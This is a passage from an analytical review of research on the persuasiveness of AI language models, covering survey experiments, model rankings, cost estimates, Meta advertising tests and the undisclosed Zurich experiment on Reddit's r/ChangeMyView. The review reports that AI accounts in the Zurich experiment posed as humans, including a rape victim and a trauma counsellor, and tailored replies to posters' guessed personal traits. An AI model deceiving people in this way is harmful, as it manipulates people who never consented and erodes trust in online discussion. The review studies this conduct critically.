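The small gain from tailoring is consistent with an American study. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages with tailored ones and with interactive ones that encouraged people to think the issue through. Neither the tailored nor the interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than the generic ones.

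Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear advantage for conversation, while the other study found it "not clearly more persuasive." Differences in the issues, the models or the kind of conversation could explain the disagreement. The second finding is also consistent with a modest gain. With the standard deviation of 25 points assumed above, an experiment with 300 people per group would miss a true gain of three points about two times in three.

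The effect of a message without a conversation is the most relevant figure for judging a public post, because most readers never talk with the author. In the UK experiments, GPT-4o's conversations were 41% more persuasive than its written messages. The difference was 2.9 points, which implies an effect of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also found that written messages from AI changed attitudes, in three experiments with 4,829 people on issues including a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

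### Ranking the leading models

Chen, Kalla and Le compared seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for undocumented immigrants.

In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, while a real campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. This comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between the two, but it doesn't isolate skill, because the chatbots could say more and answer objections. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, whereas a speaker at an ordinary pace says about 150 words in a minute.

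The second experiment used newer models, which always argued against the participant's existing view. Some received only a plain instruction to persuade, while others received the instruction that had worked best in the UK experiments, which was to use facts.

| Model | Plain instruction (points) | Instruction to use facts (points) | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
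| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude was the most persuasive on average, but GPT-5 came first with the plain instruction and last with the other. The exact order is uncertain because these estimates have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, partly because effects varied between issues and sides. GPT-5's drop is more convincing, since GPT-4.1 fell similarly in the first experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7, with standard errors of only about one point. An evaluator who tried only one instruction could easily rank the models wrongly.

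The researchers also had another model rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative. But they didn't assign these tactics at random, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already agrees with it.

### Signatures and donations

Most of these experiments measured only attitudes. The main exception is the April 2026 petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, described earlier. The increase of 19.7 percentage points in signing came from its second experiment, and the increase in the first was 12.8 points.

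The first experiment also measured other actions. After a persuasive conversation, people gave an average of 8 pence more from their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep a donation with that organisation rather than switch it to another charity. When people could raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, the conversation added about two clicks. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

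The conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. One reason may be that signing rates varied little between conditions. In the second experiment, the eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, while their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Chance also weakens the correlation between attitude change and signing. The first experiment had only about 430 people in each of its 15 conditions, so chance could move each signing rate by about two points.

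What people said they had learned predicted the change in their attitudes well (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not predict signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Until someone finds a reliable link between self-reports and signing, evaluators who care about signatures have to count them.

### Models against human persuaders

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 model-human comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. They found almost no average difference in persuasiveness (*g* = 0.02, *p* = 0.53). Here *g* is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, so on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.02 would be half a point.

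The individual results differed much more than chance would explain, so the average doesn't describe a typical contest between a model and a person. The human side included campaign videos, live opponents and written propaganda. Two of the 12 comparisons used people's ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, which rarely match its actual effect. Nearly half the participants came from one 2025 paper by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, in which the human side was always a video. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

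An older kind of comparison between AI and humans gives a similar average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, which covered other forms of AI communication, such as newscasts. AI and humans did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

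The human persuader's effort may matter too. In the 2026 experiments described at the start of this report, the AI's lead over elite debaters was just over half its lead over laypeople. But the debaters differed from laypeople in both talent and practice, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

The AI stayed ahead in those experiments even when limited to human message length and speed, so length can't explain its whole lead. The meta-analysis can't separate the effect of length from that of interaction, because all its long exchanges were conversations and all its one-off messages had fewer than 500 words.

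There is less evidence on how much pay helps human persuaders. One of the seven studies gave them an incentive to succeed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still beat them. Measuring the effect of pay would require offering it to some human persuaders at random and comparing them with the rest. Hölbling and colleagues did not record pay or effort in their analysis, so it can't be used to measure this effect either.

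### Paid attention and guessed purposes

Researchers pay most of these participants. In the UK experiments on 707 issues, people could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. But they had already signed up for a paid study, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can skip a political message in a second.

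Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that other messages also compete for attention outside an experiment. A voter might hear from both campaigns on the same day, and the two messages might largely cancel each other out.

Participants may also guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. But Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the same study, says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The difference matters because people may resist an AI they expect to argue with them and trust one they believe is neutral.

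Politeness probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect in the UK experiments remained a month later. Signing a petition with a real name also takes more commitment than moving a slider, although some people may have signed to please the researchers.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Outside an experiment, a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments that assign who sees a message measure only acceptance.

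In the researchers' own survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots and human videos were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, both raised support for lower college fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points a month later. The researchers then estimated what each lasting change of opinion would cost a campaign.

Advertising the chatbot on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. Adding 5 cents of computing per conversation brings the cost of each to $3.68. If 5 in 100 conversations persuade someone, the cost per persuaded voter is $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. Offering people $1 to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48.

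For video, they assumed a cost of $50 per 1,000 views. They also assumed that a real ad would have only 1% of the effect measured in the survey, where people had to pay attention, so it would persuade 5 in 10,000 viewers. The cost per persuaded voter is then $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

The chatbot looks cheaper largely because the researchers reduced the video's effect but not the chatbot's, as they acknowledge. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. The result changes completely with other assumptions:

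| Share of the survey effect that remains | Cost per voter, video | Cost per voter, chatbot advertised on Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Video 1%, chatbot 100% | $100 | $74 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $74 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 14% | $7 | $526 |

The experts gave estimates only for video, so the last row is just an illustration. But the researchers found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did.

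The chatbot also reaches few people. When Meta showed the $1 offer to 8,253 people, only 73 wrote the chatbot two or more messages. At that rate, 88 of every 10,000 people shown the offer would talk to the chatbot, and it would persuade about 4 of them. A video shown to 10,000 people would persuade 5, even with its effect cut to 1% of its original size. The totals are similar because the chatbot reaches only about a hundredth as many people as the video, which offsets its being a hundred times as persuasive per person reached.

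People may also object to being approached by an AI. In March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom (*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 2026). People in both countries considered contact from an AI less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than contact from a human. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future contact.

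Yet they were not clearly less willing to take part in the conversation described. Openly persuasive contact did reduce willingness in the UK, but not clearly in the US. Since nobody in this experiment received a real invitation, Meta's figure of 73 out of 8,253 is more direct evidence of how few people accept one.

### Why the best persuader may not succeed most

Ben Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that exposure varies far more between messages than persuasiveness does. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones.

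In the UK experiments, persuasiveness varied within a narrow range. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. An average persuader could therefore match the best one's total effect by reaching 1.7 times as many people.

Because success is exposure times response, the logarithm of success is the sum of their logarithms. Suppose that exposure typically varies by a factor of 10 between posts and persuasiveness by a factor of 1.4, and that the two are unrelated. Their standard deviations on a logarithmic scale (base 10) are then 1 and 0.146, and the share of the variation in success that comes from persuasiveness is:

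0.146² / (1² + 0.146²) ≈ 2%

An experiment could measure every post's persuasiveness perfectly and still leave 98% of this variation unexplained. Persuasiveness would explain more than 2% if persuasive posts also got more exposure, for example because readers shared them more. Experiments that assign exposure can show that a model is persuasive, but forecasting its public success also requires evidence about how many people its messages will reach and how those people will influence each other.

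## The Reddit experiment on changing people's views

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, from accounts that looked human. The people they argued with had not signed up for a study and were not paid to read the replies. The AI replies changed minds at three to six times the human rate, by the forum's own measure. But the experiment is much better suited to comparing kinds of AI reply with each other than to comparing AI with people.

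### What a delta records

Users of the forum post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to challenge it. If a reply leads the original poster to reconsider, they answer with the symbol Δ, called a delta. The rules require every direct reply to dispute at least part of the post, so each one is an attempt at persuasion. Replies further down the thread may agree with the post or argue with other users, and they can earn deltas too.

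A delta is better evidence of persuasion than an upvote because it comes from the person whose opinion others are trying to change. But it is still a public self-report, made on a forum people visit to have their views challenged. Posters give the same symbol for a small concession as for a complete change of mind. They can also award a delta for a whole conversation, which is why *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* excluded deltas given only after some back-and-forth.

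### Three kinds of AI reply

The Zurich researchers, who remained anonymous, described their method in a draft called *Can AI Change Your View?*:

1. They left out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. They randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of AI reply, balancing the groups by topic and readability.
3. For "personalised" replies, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
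4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament.
5. An account posted the winner after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, centred on about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content.

| Reply | What the writer had to work with | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | The post and the guessed attributes | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
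| Generic AI | The post only | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| "Community aligned" AI | The post, and training on past comments that won deltas | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | Whatever the user knew | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Random assignment makes the first three rows comparable with each other. Judging by the intervals, each group had about 160 posts and there were about 70 deltas in total, so small differences are hard to detect. Personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, but the interval for that difference runs from about −7 to +10, so the experiment can't show whether knowing about the poster helped. The earlier UK experiments, which had far more participants, found only a small gain from tailoring.

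The community-aligned replies did clearly worse than the other two kinds, by about 8 points. Imitating successful comments may have made them less persuasive, but the choice of models could also explain the gap. The community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o alone, whereas the other two kinds used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

### The human comparison

The human rate comes from ordinary users, who chose which posts to answer, when to reply and how much effort to make. The researchers did not randomly assign any posts to them. The rate pools all their direct replies, so a careful argument counts the same as a one-line objection written after the poster had stopped reading. The AI accounts, by contrast, wrote a median of 226 words per comment. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the AI's lead over a person who was seriously trying to persuade.

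Any human baseline on this forum depends heavily on what is counted. *I understand your perspective* (2026) used an older collection of 13,504 posts on social and political topics, with 864,890 comments, of which 7,254 had won deltas. That is less than 1% of comments, but about 54 deltas per 100 posts. The Zurich baseline is higher than 1% partly because it excludes replies further down each thread.

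The 54 deltas per 100 posts also suggest that many posters change their minds without AI. A poster who gave a delta to an AI reply might have given one to a human who made the same point an hour later. Measuring how often this happens would require a random group of posts with no AI reply, which the experiment didn't have. Suppose 30% of posters would award at least one delta without the AI and 35% with it. The AI could then receive a delta on 17% of posts while changing the outcome on only 5%. The delta rate therefore probably overstates how many people changed their view because of the AI.

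The researchers partly accounted for careless commenters by comparing the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. Personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of these users, and generic replies had a higher rate than 98 to 99%. Among "experts", who had also won at least 30 deltas before that year, the figures were about 98% for personalised replies and 96% for generic ones.

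This is the study's best evidence that the AI replies were unusually good, since frequent commenters can't all be careless. The comparison with experts is less demanding than it sounds, because someone who won deltas for 1% of 3,000 comments would count as an expert. These users also chose which posts to answer and when.

### Selected drafts and deleted posts

Having a judge choose among 16 drafts probably raised the AI's success rate, though how much depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge picks the more persuasive of two drafts 70% of the time, the best draft has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of winning all four rounds of the tournament, compared with 6% if the judge chose at random.

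This selection makes the published rates too high as an estimate of how persuasive a single reply from one of these models is. But it belongs in an estimate of what someone trying to influence a forum could achieve, because that person could easily generate 16 drafts too.

Deleted posts are a bigger problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478. People who keep their posts up may be more engaged and more willing to award deltas, so dropping the others probably raised the AI's rates. The researchers don't say in the draft whether the human baseline also excluded deleted posts. If it did, much of this bias would cancel out.

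In the worst case, none of the 583 dropped posts would have produced a delta. If the three groups also lost posts equally, the AI's rates would fall to about 8% for personalised and generic replies and 4% for community-aligned ones, all still above the human rate of 2.7%. The Decoder reports that the accounts won 137 deltas from 1,783 comments over the whole run, or about 8%, which is also well above the human rate. That total covers more comments than the 478 in the analysis, so it can't confirm the rates for each kind of reply.

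Deletion could also distort the comparison between the three kinds of AI reply, because it happened after the posts were assigned. For example, if personalised replies made some people uneasy enough to delete their posts, the people left in that group would be those who reacted better. The direction of this bias is unknown.

### What the poster could see

Herding can influence the original poster's delta less than a vote count, because only one person decides whether to award it. But upvotes can still move a reply up the page and make it look more credible to the poster, and other users may support its argument before the poster has decided. If posters can see that an account has already won several deltas, they may also take its next reply more seriously.

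Human replies also benefit from votes and supportive comments, so herding can explain the AI's lead only if the AI replies received much more of this help. In the news-site experiment described earlier, one extra upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote up. If an upvote raised the chance of a delta by the same proportion, the human rate would rise from 2.7% to 3.6%. Reaching the generic AI rate would take nearly seven such increases, compounded, with no similar help for human replies. If the AI replies were more popular than the average human reply, herding probably exaggerated their lead somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

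Exposure could matter more, because the AI replies arrived while the poster was probably still reading. An early reply can also get credit for an obvious argument before anyone else makes it. If posters read every AI reply but only half of the human ones, the human success rate among replies they read would be 5.4%. Combined with the worst case for deleted posts, this would reduce the generic AI's success rate from about six times the human rate to 1.4 times.

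Both assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the AI. The researchers also report that their results held after they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared, which makes a large timing effect less likely. But they don't give the adjusted rates, and they don't mention adjusting for votes, position on the page or the number of competing replies.

Several other features of the experiment could have changed the size of the lead. The accounts invented personal histories. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of the AI comments and found first-person claims to an identity or experience in 43% of them. They didn't analyse the deltas, so this doesn't show whether the false claims made the comments more persuasive. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that Reddit removed many of the accounts and that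 some of the posters may have been bots.

| Feature | Probable effect on the AI's lead |
|---|---|
| AI accounts claimed experiences they never had | Increases it, if human users were mostly honest |
| Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts | Reduces it, if some replies disappeared before the poster read them |
| A human reply counted as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the conversation below it | Reduces it, unless AI replies benefited equally |
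| The AI skipped posts about recent events | Unknown, because those posts may be easier or harder to argue with |
| Some posters may have been bots | Unknown, because bots may award deltas more or less readily than people |

### Ten thousand points of karma

The researchers also reported that their accounts gathered more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, which comes mainly from votes. Karma is weaker evidence of persuasion than the deltas because anyone can vote, including people who already disagreed with the original post, and every direct reply gives those people an argument for their side.

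Social amplification can also affect karma much more than it can affect one poster's decision, since random votes on Reddit have changed later scores. A few very popular comments could account for much of the total karma.

The karma total is less impressive per comment, averaging about six points if the 1,783 comments earned all of it. The researchers give no figure for human comments on the same posts, so we can't tell whether six is high. The archive also includes comments from five forums, so some of the karma may have come from outside r/ChangeMyView.

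### OpenAI's test outside the thread

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a test that used the same forum without posting anything on it. OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models write new replies. Human evaluators saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 ratings.

Four models, including GPT-4o and o1, scored roughly between the 80th and 90th percentiles, so a randomly chosen AI reply had about an 80% to 90% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI concluded that the models were not clearly superhuman, which it defined as scoring above the 95th percentile.

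This design avoids several of the Zurich study's problems. Ratings didn't depend on how early a reply appeared or whether the poster later deleted the post. The human replies were also a stronger comparison, since OpenAI chose persuasive ones instead of pooling all replies.

The main weakness is that the evaluators were not the people whose views the replies were meant to change. They judged how persuasive a reply seemed, which often differs from how much it persuades. Their judgements probably favour AI if evaluators reward fluent writing, and may also undervalue human replies that worked by addressing something a particular poster cared about.

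The two studies' percentiles can't be compared directly. OpenAI's percentile compares individual replies, while the Zurich percentile compares the AI's average success rate with the rates of individual users. A model could therefore do equally well in both studies and get quite different percentiles.

OpenAI continued to run two persuasion tests with human evaluators for its next small reasoning model, according to the *o3-mini system card*. In April 2025, however, the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, under which it had reported these results. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion risks to other measures, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

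OpenAI has not replaced the test with a new persuasion threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice, calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory". It argues that monitoring models after release may address these risks better than testing them beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gave Preparedness Framework results for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but persuasion was no longer a category. Monitoring can show how people use a model and how far its messages spread, but it doesn't replace a controlled measure of how persuasive the model is.

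### What outsiders can check

The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators informed users on 26 April in an announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission. They objected in particular to AI accounts posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and to the use of personal information that posters had not agreed to share. They also reported that the researchers had ethics approval for "values based arguments" but switched to personalised ones without first consulting their ethics commission.

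The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study unworkable. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the study's insights were important and its risks minimal.

404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that after Reddit announced it was preparing legal demands, the university told reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers also permanently stopped using the data. A downloaded copy of the draft is still available through a link in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire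 for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers wrote this short summary while they still described the experiment as ongoing, so its rates may not be final.

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released the archive of AI comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed. The archive doesn't show which model wrote each comment or which of the three groups the comment belonged to, so outsiders can't recalculate the rates of 18%, 17% and 9%, or find out whether one model won most of the deltas. They would also need the researchers' own records to check the effects of deletion and timing. The researchers registered their plan in advance, but outsiders would still need the data to confirm the results.

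Repeating the experiment would be difficult too. Researchers who ask for permission would have to disclose the AI, and people may respond differently to a reply they know an AI wrote. Without permission, researchers would face the same objections, and Reddit has promised to get better at detecting such accounts. The audience may also have changed. After the disclosure, Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

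The experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which all came out in 2024. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-5.6 and then to the model described in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Newer models may well write more persuasive replies, but they may also refuse to pose as a trauma victim or need different instructions to argue well. The 18% rate is therefore not an upper limit or a reliable forecast for current models.

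## Advertising tests where the platform picks the audience

In the Reddit experiment, the researchers could at least decide at random which kind of AI reply each post received. Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram have less control. They write an ad, set a budget and describe an audience, and Meta, which owns both sites, chooses which members of that audience see the ad. Meta's tool for testing two ads against each other, called an A/B test, usually shows them to different kinds of people, so it isn't an easy way to find out whether AI-written ads work on real people.

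### How an ad auction picks viewers

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, describe how Meta delivers an ad:

1. The advertiser chooses a goal (such as likes or purchases), an audience, a budget and a bid.
2. Whenever someone in that audience is about to see an ad, Meta holds an auction among all the ads aimed at that person.
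3. For each ad, a model predicts how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants. Meta also estimates the ad's quality from its content and past feedback.
4. Meta combines the bid, the prediction and the quality estimate into one score, and the person sees the ad with the highest score.

The exact formula is secret, but a simplified version is:

score = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality

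The wording of an ad affects who sees it. Suppose an advertiser bids 50 cents per like on an ad for a hiking article, and the ad's quality adds half a cent to its score. Meta's model predicts a 10% chance that Maya will like the ad and a 5% chance that Tom will, so the ad scores 5.5 cents for Maya and 3 cents for Tom. If the best rival ad scores 4 cents for both, only Maya sees the hiking ad. A new opening line might raise Tom's predicted chance to 8% and the ad's score for him to 4.5 cents, and then he would see it too.

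In an A/B test, Meta splits the audience at random, so that half can see only ad A and the other half only ad B. The two halves are alike on average, but each ad still has to win auctions within its half. If the model predicts that A will appeal to one kind of person and B to another, the people who see the two ads will differ, which is called divergent delivery.

### Equal ads with different click rates

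Suppose an audience contains keen clickers, who click on 10% of the ads they see, and reluctant clickers, who click on 2%. Ads A and B are equally good, so each person is equally likely to click on either. But A's wording resembles earlier ads that keen clickers liked, so Meta's model wrongly predicts that they will prefer it.

| | Keen clickers who see it | Reluctant clickers who see it | Clicks | Click rate |
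|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 800 | 200 | 80 + 4 = 84 | 8.4% |
| Ad B | 400 | 600 | 40 + 12 = 52 | 5.2% |

Ad A appears to be about 60% better. A larger test wouldn't help, because with a million viewers per ad the gap would still be 3.2 points and would look even more certain.

A worse ad can even win. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give an example with two types of people, where the percentages are the extra responses each ad causes:

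| | Less responsive people | More responsive people | Share of viewers who are more responsive | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 12% | 31% | 42% | 20% |
| Ad B | 8% | 29% | 74% | 24% |

Ad A works better on both types, but B wins overall because a larger share of its viewers are the more responsive type. If that share were 57% for both ads, A would win by 23% to 20%. The advertiser can't detect the reversal, because Meta doesn't report results by these hidden types.

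### Evidence from real tests

Braun and Schwartz observed divergent delivery in 2018 while testing 14 Facebook ads to help the City of Detroit recruit staff. They targeted every ad at people aged 18 to 40 near the city, but women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of the people who saw those for a patrol officer.

This gap is modest, and researchers could correct for it by reweighting the results by gender, but they can't correct for characteristics that Facebook uses and doesn't report. The two groups could still differ in those characteristics even if they had the same share of women.

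Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta at least part-time, had access to much more data. They compared the viewers of the two ads in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to describe a user. Chance alone would make about 5% of such comparisons statistically significant, but 25% were. Many of these advertisers had deliberately given their ads different audiences or budgets. But even among tests with matching goals, audiences, budgets and bids, 18% of comparisons were significant for ads meant to reach many people, and 32% for ads meant to produce purchases or similar actions.

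Researchers have often overlooked this problem. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used these tools. Most wrongly presented their tests as randomised experiments and their findings as causal, and this was about as common in later studies as in earlier ones. David Hardisty, who co-wrote the review, warns in UBC Sauder's *Facebook is constantly experimenting on consumers* (2025) that an ad with many more clicks may simply have reached a small group who really like it.

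Advertisers can still use A/B tests to learn which ad will do better on the same platform with the same delivery system, but these tests measure success rather than persuasive capability.

### AI-written ads on Meta

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested whether AI-written ads do better when the model tailors them to an audience. They used 20 non-political articles from The Guardian and four audiences: women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. For each article, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of LLaMA 3.1 each wrote one general ad and three tailored ads per audience, for a total of 780 ads.

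The three kinds of tailoring were:

- **Linguistic:** the ad uses a tone or form of address meant for the audience, such as "Hey adventurers!" for young adults.
- **Conceptual:** the ad adds themes that are not in the article, such as empowerment for women.
- **Contextual:** the ad emphasises parts of the article that might interest the audience.

GPT-4o then scored all the ads for persuasiveness, relevance and faithfulness to the article. The researchers used these scores to pick 13 texts for live tests, all promoting one article about a difficult hike in Corsica. GPT-4o had written seven of them, Gemini five and LLaMA one. Only one of the 12 tailored ads scored higher than the general ad.

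Each audience had its own A/B test in the UK, with five versions of the ad: a picture without text, the general text and the three tailored texts. All had the same picture and a budget of €20 a day for three days, and Meta's system delivered the ads to maximize engagement. Each version reached between 482 and 816 people. The table shows the proportion who engaged, for example by liking, sharing, commenting on or saving the ad.

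| Audience | Picture only | General | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55+ | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

Tailoring produced no consistent gain, which fits the small benefit it had in the UK survey experiments. In three of the four audiences, the picture alone did about as well as or better than the general ad, so the text may have had little to do with much of this engagement.

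The statistical analysis compared each text with the picture alone, and none of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant effect on average. Compared directly with the general ad, linguistic tailoring did about six points better among women and young adults, but five points worse among older people. Each of these gaps is about 2.4 standard errors, which would be notable in a single planned comparison but is weak evidence among 12 comparisons.

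El Fraihi and colleagues found that linguistic tailoring significantly reduced engagement among older adults (p ≈ 0.005) in a model that pools all four tests. But in the test aimed at older people, the linguistically tailored ad did about as well as the picture alone, so its wording may have reduced their engagement less than the pooled result suggests.

The researchers also surveyed 200 people from each audience, showing them the four texts for that audience. The general ad was the favourite among men, women and young adults. Among women, 41.8% found it the most appealing, and no tailored ad got more than 20.9%. Yet on Meta, the general ad had the lowest engagement of all five versions among women and young adults. Older people preferred the conceptual ad but thought others like them would prefer the linguistic one.

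The survey and the live test differed in format as well as audience. Survey participants compared four texts side by side, while Meta's users saw one ad among everything else in their feed. Neither test measured whether people changed their minds.

El Fraihi and colleagues warn against reading the live results as causal, since they "cannot be attributed to message content alone" when Meta's system kept choosing viewers within each group. This warning is especially important because they chose engagement as their goal. Among the tests with matching settings that Burtch and colleagues examined, those aimed at engagement departed further from chance than those with any of the other four goals.

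The study also can't show whether AI writes better ads than people do, because AI wrote every text. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones might tailor ads more effectively.

### Wording that changes who sees an ad

El Fraihi and colleagues then reran the tailored ads, specifying only that the audience be in the UK, and recorded whom Meta showed them to. They ran 30 identical copies of each ad for 12 hours to average out chance variation.

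| Ad | Measured group | Picture only | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to men | Men | 62.7% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Tailored to women | Men | 62.7% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| Tailored to ages 18–24 | Aged 18–24 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Tailored to ages 55+ | Aged 55+ | 14.1% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |

The largest shifts towards an intended audience were about eight percentage points. Adding the linguistic text for women reduced the share of men from 62.7% to 54.4%, and the contextual text for young adults raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%. Two of the ads for older people reached fewer older people than the picture alone did.

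This experiment had no general text, so part of each shift could come from adding any text. But the linguistic ads for men and women both had text, and the share of men in their audiences differed by almost ten percentage points, so wording alone can change who sees an ad.

Meta's ad ranking could also change the size of the audience. Suppose two ads each have a budget of €100, and 5% of viewers respond to either one. Meta's model predicts more responses to ad A, so A wins auctions at a lower price, paying €8 per 1,000 views while B pays €10. A then reaches 12,500 people and gets 625 responses, while B reaches 10,000 and gets 500. A gets 25% more responses because its text scores higher in Meta's ranking, even though readers are equally likely to respond to either ad. Unlike the popularity ranking in Music Lab, this kind of ranking can favour a text before anyone has responded to it.

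El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's system favoured tailored ads, because these usually cost less per engagement. Among young adults, for example, the linguistic ad cost €0.10 per engagement and the general ad €0.13. But the linguistic ad also had the highest engagement rate in that group, which lowers the cost per engagement too. The delivery experiment is stronger evidence that Meta's system reacts to wording, though it doesn't show that this made the ads more successful.

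Training a model to maximise engagement per euro could therefore make it better at winning auctions without making it better at persuading people.

### Ways to get comparable audiences

In a holdout test, Meta's system selects viewers as usual but withholds the ad from a random control group. When the ad wins an auction for someone in that group, the next best ad appears instead. The people who see the ad and those who would have seen it are alike on average. Burtch and colleagues checked 3,204 of these tests and found significant differences between the two groups in 5% of comparisons, the rate expected by chance.

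A holdout test can measure the effect of an AI-written ad compared with no ad, among the people the system chose for it. It can't fairly compare that ad with a human-written one, because the system picks a different audience for each. In Braun and Schwartz's example, the overall effects of 20% and 24% would both be correct holdout results, even though the ad with the 20% effect works better on everyone.

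The advertiser gives up part of the audience and has to measure something people can do without seeing the ad, so likes and clicks on the ad don't count. In Detroit, the researchers set up a web page where anyone could express interest in a job.

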